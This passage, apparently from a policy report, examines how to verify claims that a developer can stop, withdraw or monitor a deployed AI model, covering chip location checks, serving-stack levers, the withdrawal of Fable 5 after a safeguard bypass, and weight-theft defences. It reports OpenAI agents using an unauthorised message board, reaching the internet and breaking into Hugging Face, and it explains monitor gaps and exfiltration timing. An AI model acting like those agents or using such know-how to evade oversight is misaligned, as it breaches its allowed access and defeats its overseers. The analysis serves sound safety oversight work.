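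Cutting the power at Site A avoids the duplication but leaves thirty servers running, and users may notice only a short delay. The developer put its sites in separate failure domains so that no single accident could stop the service, which means that cutting the power at any one site can't stop it either.

To stop the model completely, the developer has to stop the servers at all three sites, but it controls the power supply only at Site A. At Site B it needs the landlord's help, or an employee who can enter the hall and switch off the servers. At Site C it needs the cloud company's staff, unless it can stop the servers through its customer account. Stopping them through the account would be infrastructural control, and the safety argument should call it that.

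An accurate claim of physical control would read, "When the head of operations orders it, the duty engineer can cut the power to all fifteen servers at Site A within ten minutes, including the battery and generator supply. This will not reduce the number of servers running the model unless someone has turned off failover first." The second sentence is awkward for the developer, but without it a reviewer would probably assume that cutting the power is enough to reduce that number.

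Perez proposes a legal duty to keep the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it. Here, that would mean settling arrangements with the landlord and the cloud company before anything goes wrong.

### Building control into the chip

Physical control normally requires somebody on site, but some proposals would use a machine's chips to let someone elsewhere check where it is or stop it.

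Location verification is already in use. In a typical design, it works like this:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip sends back a reply with a digital signature that no other chip can produce.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after four milliseconds means that the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by cable.
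4. Other servers repeat the measurement, which narrows down the area.

NVIDIA's tool measures the delay between a chip and the company's servers, according to TechRound. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size. The method can usually show which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres. A chip on an air-gapped network could not reply to an outside server, so someone would have to inspect it in person.

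An expiring licence would be a small signed file that lets the chip work until a certain date or for a certain amount of computing. The owner would have to keep renewing it. If the issuer refused to renew it, the chip would stop or slow down once the current licence ran out. The chip would need a clock or counter that its owner could not reset.

With remote disabling, an authorised party would send a signed command, and the chip would check the signature and shut down.

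An owner could block a remote command to disable a chip by unplugging the network cable. An expiring licence would still work, because the chip would stop when the licence ran out. Licences are therefore more effective against an owner who resists, but law-abiding owners' chips would also stop if the issuer broke down and could not renew their licences. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry in each renewal, and a military customer might well refuse to depend on that.

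All three mechanisms act on chips, so none of them would affect copies of the model on other hardware.

### The dispute over chip security

Political pressure for these mechanisms comes mainly from worry about chip smuggling to China. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as wanting any chip that leaves the United States to be "tagged". In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters argue that location checks would let American companies export more, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. Some policymakers and commentators have gone further and suggested kill switches in exported chips.

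NVIDIA replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. This is a strong objection to remote disabling, because a thief with the signing key could switch off a hospital's chips as well as smuggled ones. The objection is weaker against location checks, which can report where a chip is without giving anyone the power to stop it. NVIDIA says its own tracking software gives it no way to control or interfere with the machines that run it.

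The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the main bill, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

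NVIDIA's later actions support Foster's account. NVIDIA first described Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive appeared before Congress, NVIDIA announced a wider export compliance programme. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that cloud companies outside the US that rent out NVIDIA's chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

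The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 9 December it had not become law, but it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass new export controls within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

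The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to help show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections, company attestations and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text specifies only "periodic" inspections, and a company that knows an inspector is coming could move its chips first. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound and applies equally to anyone who checks a list of sites for a safety argument.

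Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether the bill involves kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause the group quotes provides only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" a mechanism such as a kill switch. The Commerce Department could not use the Act to demand one, but a chip maker could still add one voluntarily. If the clause survives in the final text, the Act will help officials locate exported chips without giving anyone a new way to turn them off. A safety argument should not count the Act as a means of stopping a model.

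### What possession supports

A party that holds the machines can support the claims that it can stop the model copies on them and that it can keep outsiders from reaching those copies. For example, Los Alamos could disconnect Venado from every other network, and then nobody elsewhere could reach its copy of o3.

Controlling one set of machines gives no power over copies of the model running on others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face shut them out of its own systems without knowing where the intrusion came from, but it had no way to switch off the machines the agents were running on.

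The holder of the machines may also not know when to act. According to Perez, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. It could have stopped them during that time but didn't yet know they were responsible. Even a holder that monitors its machines may learn of a problem too late. Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a thirty-minute delay is fast enough, given how quickly agents act.

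Holding the machines also doesn't guarantee the ability to retrain the model. A customer with its own data centre may have the weights and enough chips, but retraining also takes suitable software and data, people with the right skills and, in many cases, the developer's permission. If the weights are encrypted and someone else has the key, the customer may not even be able to read them. A safety argument that relies on the holder to correct the model, as well as stop it, needs separate evidence that the holder can correct it.

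## Checking infrastructural control: who runs the service

Under the infrastructural account, whoever runs the serving stack controls the model. This party can remotely close one customer's account while the model keeps answering everyone else, whereas cutting the power at a data centre stops everything that runs there. Its control covers only the requests that pass through its own stack, so a reviewer has to find out which stack each customer's requests go through and who runs it.

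### From one access key to the whole model

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed five categories of measures a developer could take if a deployed model turned out to be dangerous: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They drew much of the list from an earlier appendix by Shevlane and colleagues, and modelled the procedure for using it on how computer-security teams respond to break-ins. A developer can combine mild measures, so it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and switching the model off.

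The table covers the main levers in a serving stack. Revoking a key and rolling back a version are additions to the categories above.

| Lever | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke an access key | Every program that uses the key | The customer's other keys, and any new key it creates |
| Block an account | Everything the customer does through the service | Someone who opens another account or uses another company's app |
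| Limit the rate | The number of prompts, users or applications | Harm that takes only one answer |
| Filter requests and answers | Content that the filter recognises as dangerous | Requests that someone has disguised well enough |
| Disable a tool | Browsing, running code and other actions through the service | Commands that a customer's own software finds in the model's text and runs |
| Roll back a version | Every request that would have gone to the newer version | Faults that the older version shares |
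| Withdraw the model | Every request to that model through the service | Copies on other services, and other models with the same abilities |

Some of these controls can take effect automatically. On Claude Platform on AWS, a service that Anthropic runs for Amazon's customers, short-term keys last at most twelve hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. An agent there can work for up to six hours without a message from a user, then must wait for one. Agents on Anthropic's own service have no such limit. The pause is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. However, a customer could presumably write a script that sends the message automatically, so the limit doesn't guarantee that a person has looked at what the agent is doing.

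Blocking one person can be difficult if they misuse the model through another company's app, because the party running the service may see only the app's account. That party can cut off the app, along with its innocent users, or ask the app's maker to identify the person responsible. O'Brien and colleagues note that identifying the person may require identity checks and an agreement to share data.

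They also describe two invented cases that show how the levers combine. In one, people use a model to build agents that try to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets, and nobody knows who is behind some of them. The developer limits the number of prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping its approved customers connected, but withdraws the model from them too because the attackers could use stolen passwords or keys to break into their accounts and regain access.

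Some measures on the list need other kinds of control, such as physical control to cut the power or control through training to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models. They advise developers to write the restrictions into customer contracts, so that customers agree to them before an emergency.

Later work has mostly built on the list. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes it in a wider set of defences and stresses that the levers need continuous logging and thresholds for when staff should use them. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act partly overlap with the list. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that companies and regulators would agree on an industry-wide standard, but by June 2026 developers still had no common test for how serious a problem had to be before they restricted a model.

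### Finding out who runs a model on a commercial cloud

A developer can use these levers only where it runs the serving stack. Cloud companies usually state in their documentation who runs it, and this can differ between two services from the same company.

| Service | Who runs it | What the developer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No direct access to the machines, the logs or customers' prompts |
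| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The model and its rate limits; Amazon handles sign-in and billing |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines or its own | The model, and content that Anthropic's safety systems have flagged |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No access to prompts or outputs |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google monitors use and can suspend customers | For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, prompts and answers that customers must agree to share |

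When a company buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may or may not be able to stop the copies that company uses. On Bedrock, AWS keeps a separate account for each developer in each region, so a claim that a model has been withdrawn from Bedrock should cover every region.

On Microsoft's Foundry service, who runs a model also depends on which company developed it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs Claude there even when the machines belong to Microsoft. But Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, and they don't connect to any service that OpenAI runs. If OpenAI banned a customer from its own service, that presumably wouldn't affect the customer's Microsoft account unless Microsoft acted too.

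The host can also restrict a customer's access itself. Microsoft can slow or suspend a customer that repeatedly breaks its rules, and Google Cloud can suspend or end a customer's access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions. For the Fable models, Amazon's abuse detection runs offline on stored prompts and answers, so it can lead to a suspension but cannot block an answer.

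Customers also have some control. The Fable models on Bedrock work only if a customer lets Amazon store its prompts for possible review. AWS says an organisation can set a policy forbidding its staff to allow this, which blocks those models for all of them. A bank could therefore, without asking Amazon or Anthropic, stop its employees from using Fable 5 through Bedrock.

A reviewer should record the date of each of these checks. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share data with Anthropic. Amazon now describes that setting as legacy and says it shares no data. A safety argument that relied on Anthropic seeing how Bedrock customers used Fable 5 would have been out of date within months.

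A developer without access can still ask the host to act. The developer's control claim should then state when someone at the host can respond and what confirmation the developer will get. Anthropic had to make this kind of request in June 2026.

### Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same weights, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against hacking and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told US officials about it on Thursday night. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, a source at Anthropic said, the government gave the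 company 90 minutes to take both models down.

The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later the script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

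The withdrawal therefore took about four hours and forty minutes from the written order, or nine hours from the 1 p.m. call. Neither figure measures how quickly Anthropic's engineers can remove a model, because the company's leaders spent part of that time arguing with officials. Anthropic's statement doesn't include the time when the company instructed its engineers. Anyone who cites this case in a safety argument should treat it as evidence about the whole process, including the decision, and time the technical steps separately.

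Willison's log also covers only one person's access to Anthropic's own service. On Bedrock, Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), from Pingoru, another outage tracker, puts the notice at 9:26 p.m., about half an hour before Willison lost access. The notice shows that Anthropic needed Amazon's help and that Amazon was willing to give it late on a Friday evening, but not when the Bedrock copies stopped responding. Amazon had raised the alarm itself, so it may have been quicker to help than a host that opposed the withdrawal.

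#### Why everyone lost access

The order applied to users based on their nationality, which Anthropic could not check, regardless of where they were. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, according to Axios, but blocking access by country doesn't identify a French engineer working in California.

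A short list of approved customers didn't keep Mythos 5 available either, because the list contained organisations, and an approved organisation may employ people of many nationalities. Any plan to keep trusted customers connected in an emergency therefore depends on what the list records about them. A list that separates hospitals from shops may be useless if the order concerns citizenship, age or another fact that nobody collected.

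The withdrawal was precise in another respect, because Anthropic removed two models and left all its others running. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, and the error message mentioned this option. But a program written to use only Fable 5 would still have received an error and failed until someone changed it.

More than a hundred executives from cybersecurity and technology companies signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US cyber official, said the halt would cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did.

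The disruption would probably have been worse if the models had been available for longer. O'Brien and colleagues note that in two earlier cases, Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days. The June case is therefore weak evidence that a company would act as quickly with a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year.

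#### Whose decision it was

The government had no direct control over the service. It had to get Anthropic to act, and Anthropic had to get Amazon to take some of the steps. The order threatened criminal and civil penalties, but export-control specialists quoted in the Miami Herald doubted that the rules cover remote access to a model at all. Perez adds that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. A safety argument that relies on a government to force a withdrawal should cover the possibility that the company goes to court instead.

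It is also unclear how much danger the withdrawal removed. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including some from other developers, could find the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have switched to another model. Being able to withdraw a model quickly reduces risk only to the extent that the model offers something people can't easily get elsewhere.

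#### The return in stages

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the commercial clouds as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day.

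Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers passing through the serving stack. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The lasting remedy was therefore a filter, one of the milder measures O'Brien and colleagues list. The complete withdrawal kept the models offline while Anthropic built the filter.

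Perez thinks current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this conditional, step-by-step return. A control claim can cover it by naming who may restart the model and what evidence that person needs. Otherwise, the people who opposed the shutdown could switch the model back on.

The dispute also prompted work on the missing thresholds. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a bypass is. It would score four things: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. The commitment sets no deadline for confirming the severity or for completing the countermeasures.

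### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

On 27 February 2026, just as the government was cutting off Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, prohibits three uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

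OpenAI argued that infrastructural control would let it enforce these limits. The Department would use the models only through the cloud, with a "safety stack" operated by OpenAI, so the company could run classifiers on the models' use and update them as needed. OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody had crossed the limits. It would not put models on devices in the field, where someone might use them in autonomous weapons. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also be involved, and the company could end the contract if the Department broke it.

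OpenAI contrasted this with the approach of other developers that it said had relied mainly on usage policies for national security work. OpenAI has a point, because a filter can block a use that a policy can only forbid.

#### The charge of "safety theater"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the argument in a staff memo that leaked a few days later. He called the deal "80% safety theater", meaning that most of its protection was for show, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) dates the memo to the Friday of the agreement, so Amodei wrote it before OpenAI had published its full explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei also called public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies" in the memo, and that he later apologised over it.

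Amodei was a competitor in a bitter dispute, and nobody can measure a figure like 80%. But there is a good technical reason to doubt that classifiers could verify these limits. A classifier can judge only the information it receives. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones were in the same place every Tuesday night. The request looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to know where the data came from and why the analyst wanted the answer.

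Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for Fable 5 to detect hacking requests, a task that suits them better than detecting surveillance. A request to break into a computer often contains visible signs of its purpose, such as code that exploits a flaw, whereas surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additions to the agreement. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban covers "deliberate" tracking with data bought from companies. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. These changes made the promise clearer, and OpenAI could enforce the exclusion of whole agencies by controlling accounts. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the ban depend on what people meant to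 do, which is even harder for a classifier to establish.

The limit on weapons has a similar gap. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. That is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a weapon that stays connected. Only the contract can rule this out, and its published wording bans the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". OpenAI's own limit has no such condition. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the ban.

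#### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can compare the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its summary, but this material doesn't include the whole contract or show whether the classifiers are running, how often they miss something, or who receives the alerts. The word "cloud" doesn't help much in identifying who runs the service, since Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own commercial cloud. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety stack in this deployment, but its announcement doesn't name the host or explain whether the Department or the host could switch the filters off.

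In June, anyone with an Anthropic account could check whether Fable 5 was still responding, but only people with access to the classified system can make a comparable check on OpenAI's agreement.

An inspector with that access could settle much of the question. They could submit harmless test requests that imitate each banned use, including some that look like routine analysis, and count how many the filters caught. OpenAI would then have to show who received each alert, whether that person could block the account without asking the Department, and how long the response took. Until someone reports such results, a safety argument can cite OpenAI's agreement as evidence of what the company says it is allowed to do, but not that its filters would catch a banned use.

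## Checking informational control: who has copies and who can see the use

A developer that runs its own service can withdraw a model from it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But the withdrawal achieves little if someone else has the weights, and the developer won't withdraw the model unless somebody notices a reason to. Informational control covers both who has copies of the model and who can see how they are used, and a reviewer should check the two separately.

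### The file and the tool

A developer can offer its model as a tool and keep the weights to itself. Shevlane calls this approach structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer has to set rules for users and also stop them from altering or rebuilding the model, since they could otherwise get around the rules.

Releasing only part of the software is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but withheld the code that made it produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Shevlane points out that users then either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Withholding the code couldn't block only the harmful uses, because running a model for bad purposes takes no more knowledge than running it for good ones.

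Others can reproduce some of a model's abilities without having its weights. Users can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is one reason developers set quotas. Know-how can also leak, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that people can pass on some design techniques in a brief conversation. Being the only holder of the weights therefore supports the claim that nobody else can run this model, but not the claim that nobody else can build one like it.

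Some critics object that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing the weights wouldn't transfer the developer's power to the public, because it would let each user run the model freely without giving anyone power over how others use it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

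The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it because they can't list all the copies or get every holder to delete theirs. Removing the file from the original download page only prevents new downloads from that page.

A licence can still deter some misuse by forbidding certain uses, because the developer could sue a known company that breaks the terms. This threat is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal, whom the developer can't identify and who has little to lose in court. Even with a known company, being able to sue doesn't mean the developer could stop the company from running its copy.

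Safeguards inside the model also help a little. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse them from people who lack the skill or patience to retrain it. Shevlane describes stronger protections that researchers proposed between 2018 and 2021:

- The developer can train a smaller, simpler version of the model that is less suited to retraining.
- It can add weights that make no difference until someone changes them, and then ruin the model's performance.
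- It can make the model work well only with a secret key, which it can store in protected hardware.

The secret key works better for a copy delivered to one customer than for a published one, because a key that everyone receives protects nothing. Even for delivered copies, Shevlane calls the task "an uphill struggle". In a safety argument, such safeguards can count as making misuse harder, provided someone has measured how much work it takes to remove them.

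### What withdrawal achieves when open models are close behind

Open-weight models also weaken safety arguments about closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

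Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January and promises to withdraw it if criminals use it for hacking. If open models lag closed ones by six months, an open model with similar abilities will appear around July. Withdrawing the closed model in February would deprive criminals of those abilities for about five months, but withdrawing it in August would achieve almost nothing, because they could switch to the open model. These figures are rough, since the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular skill, and not every criminal can afford the machines to run a large model.

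Withdrawal remains useful when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. If an agent has started deleting customers' records, stopping it prevents further deletions, however good the open models are. A safety argument that relies on withdrawal should treat misuse and misbehavior separately. For misuse, it should estimate how long withdrawal would reduce the risk and give a date for revising the estimate.

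### When someone steals the weights

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The developer can still run, change and shut down its own copies, but it no longer decides who else can use the model. The thief can remove the safeguards, sell the weights or publish them.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security. Level 1 protects against amateurs. Level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as those of large states, and level 5 is for their top-priority operations.

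Leading developers were broadly at level 3 in mid-2026, according to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*. An undated talk, *Security*, put most of them between levels 2 and 3, though the speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate that nothing public confirmed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of level 5. On these estimates, a developer can reasonably claim that criminals don't have its weights, but the same claim about a determined foreign intelligence service is doubtful.

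Some protections limit who can reach the weights file. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises developers to encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and to keep them on secure servers instead of personal devices. In May 2025 Anthropic described requiring two people to approve certain actions and limiting how much data can leave its network. It designed these measures to protect against thieves who don't work for a state. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy also covers insiders, and recommends that the industry guard against them up to and including the chief executive.

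People can gain unauthorised access to a model without copying its weights. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as access to the model and doesn't mention stolen weights. The difference matters for control because a developer can end unauthorised access by closing the route, but it can't affect a stolen copy by changing its own service.

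### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second can send them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Even if an alarm went off immediately, a thief might finish copying the weights before anyone had worked out what the alarm meant.

If the developer allows only 100 gigabytes a day to leave the data centre, stealing the same file would take ten days even if the thief used the whole allowance. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this defence is appealing because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a building, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, however they got in. The limit has to leave room for customers' answers, but text takes up little space and compresses well. A service that sends out video would need a much higher limit.

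The extra days help only if somebody is looking for the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of theft in which the defender has the same chance of noticing each day. If that chance is 20%, a thief has an 80% chance of going unnoticed for one day, but only about an 11% chance of going unnoticed for ten (0.8¹⁰).

Thieves can also shrink the file before sending it. Brown and colleagues estimate that heavy compression could cut the time a theft takes from months to days, so a developer should base its limit on the smallest useful version of the file. They also tested hidden watermarks in the weights and found that these added little overhead and were effective for tracing a stolen model to its source, which can help prove a theft but can't undo it.

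A reviewer should ask whether the limit applies to each data centre or to all of them together. If a thief can reach three sites, each with its own 100-gigabyte limit, a theft that would have taken ten days takes a little over three. The limit also doesn't protect against someone who walks out with a drive, or a cloud company that already has its own copy.

### Counting the copies

To check physical control, a reviewer uses an inventory of machines that shows where the weights are now. To check informational control, the reviewer also needs a list of everyone who has ever been able to copy the weights, including cloud companies, customers, contractors and former staff. The list should cover every version of the model. Developers often keep versions without safeguards for safety research, and these may be the most dangerous copies to lose. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's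 February 2026 risk report seems to group such versions under the name of the public model, so a single entry could cover several sets of weights.

Even a developer searching its own servers can miss a copy. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set out to shut down the family of research models that had done most of the damage. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using those models was off and that the weights were secured. Six days later OpenAI found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Staff may have overlooked it because it had been used so little.

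A usable claim about copies might read: "On 1 December the weights were at our two data centres and in one cloud company's storage. Fourteen employees can read them, each only with a colleague's approval. No more than 100 gigabytes a day can leave our two sites combined. We would probably not notice if the cloud company's staff made a copy." A reviewer can see from the last sentence that the cloud company's storage is the next thing to check.

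### What each party can see

Someone can know where the copies of a model are without knowing what people do with them. The developer, the host and the operator each see a different part of that use.

| Where the model runs | Developer | Host | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Requests, answers and accounts, within its privacy rules | The load on the machines, if it only rents them out | Its own requests, and what happens to the answers |
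| Commercial cloud | Whatever the arrangement allows; on Bedrock, no prompts or logs | Accounts, and stored requests for some models | Its own requests, and what happens to the answers |
| Air-gapped network | Only what the customer reports | Whatever its logs record | Whatever its logs record, and what happens to the answers |
| Device in the field | Any records the device sends when it reconnects | Whatever the device records | The device's actions, if someone is watching |
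| Open weights | Downloads from its own page | The load on the machines, and sometimes the requests | Its own requests, and what happens to the answers |

The operator usually knows most about the purpose and consequences of a use. For example, a bank can see that a payment went to the wrong account, while the developer sees only a request that looked normal. But the developer can compare many customers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes groups that misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and estimates how much the model helped them. Such reports are good evidence that a developer can find misuse on its own service, but they can't show how much it missed.

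Privacy rules are meant to limit what a developer can see. Customers often don't want a developer to read their requests, and a hospital or law firm may have a legal duty to prevent it. Encryption can also limit what the developer sees. It normally protects a request on its way to the server, where software decrypts it so that the model can process it. Some chips can also shield the data during processing, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. On an air-gapped network, the developer knows only what the customer tells it, which is why the court dispute over Claude raises the question of what Anthropic could see of military use.

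A developer may also fail to look at use it is entitled to see. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The company ran the service and could have switched the classifiers on at any time. A developer that claims to monitor use should therefore state what share of the traffic its monitors cover and list every route to the model that bypasses them.

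### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a hard test of visibility because OpenAI developed, hosted and operated the agents involved, so no customer's privacy or air gap hindered monitoring. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking test. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

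This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Unaware |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Unaware |
| 5 July | Staff find that an intruder has had full control of an internal software service, and take it offline | Unaware |
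| 7 July | The tests resume | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | Unaware that its agents are breaking into Hugging Face | Agents get into its systems; it detects and stops them that week |
| 16 July | Unaware of its own role | Announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Still doesn't know the source |
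| 19 July | An alert reveals other suspicious activity on its own systems | Still doesn't know the source |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and contacts the company | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

Perez reports that OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion, which fits a count from Hugging Face's announcement. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the delay as a week, which matches a count from the end of the break-in. Counted from the day the break-in began, the delay was nine days. That figure matters most for a safety argument, because it is how long agents could act outside OpenAI's systems before the company knew whom they had attacked.

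#### The warnings OpenAI had

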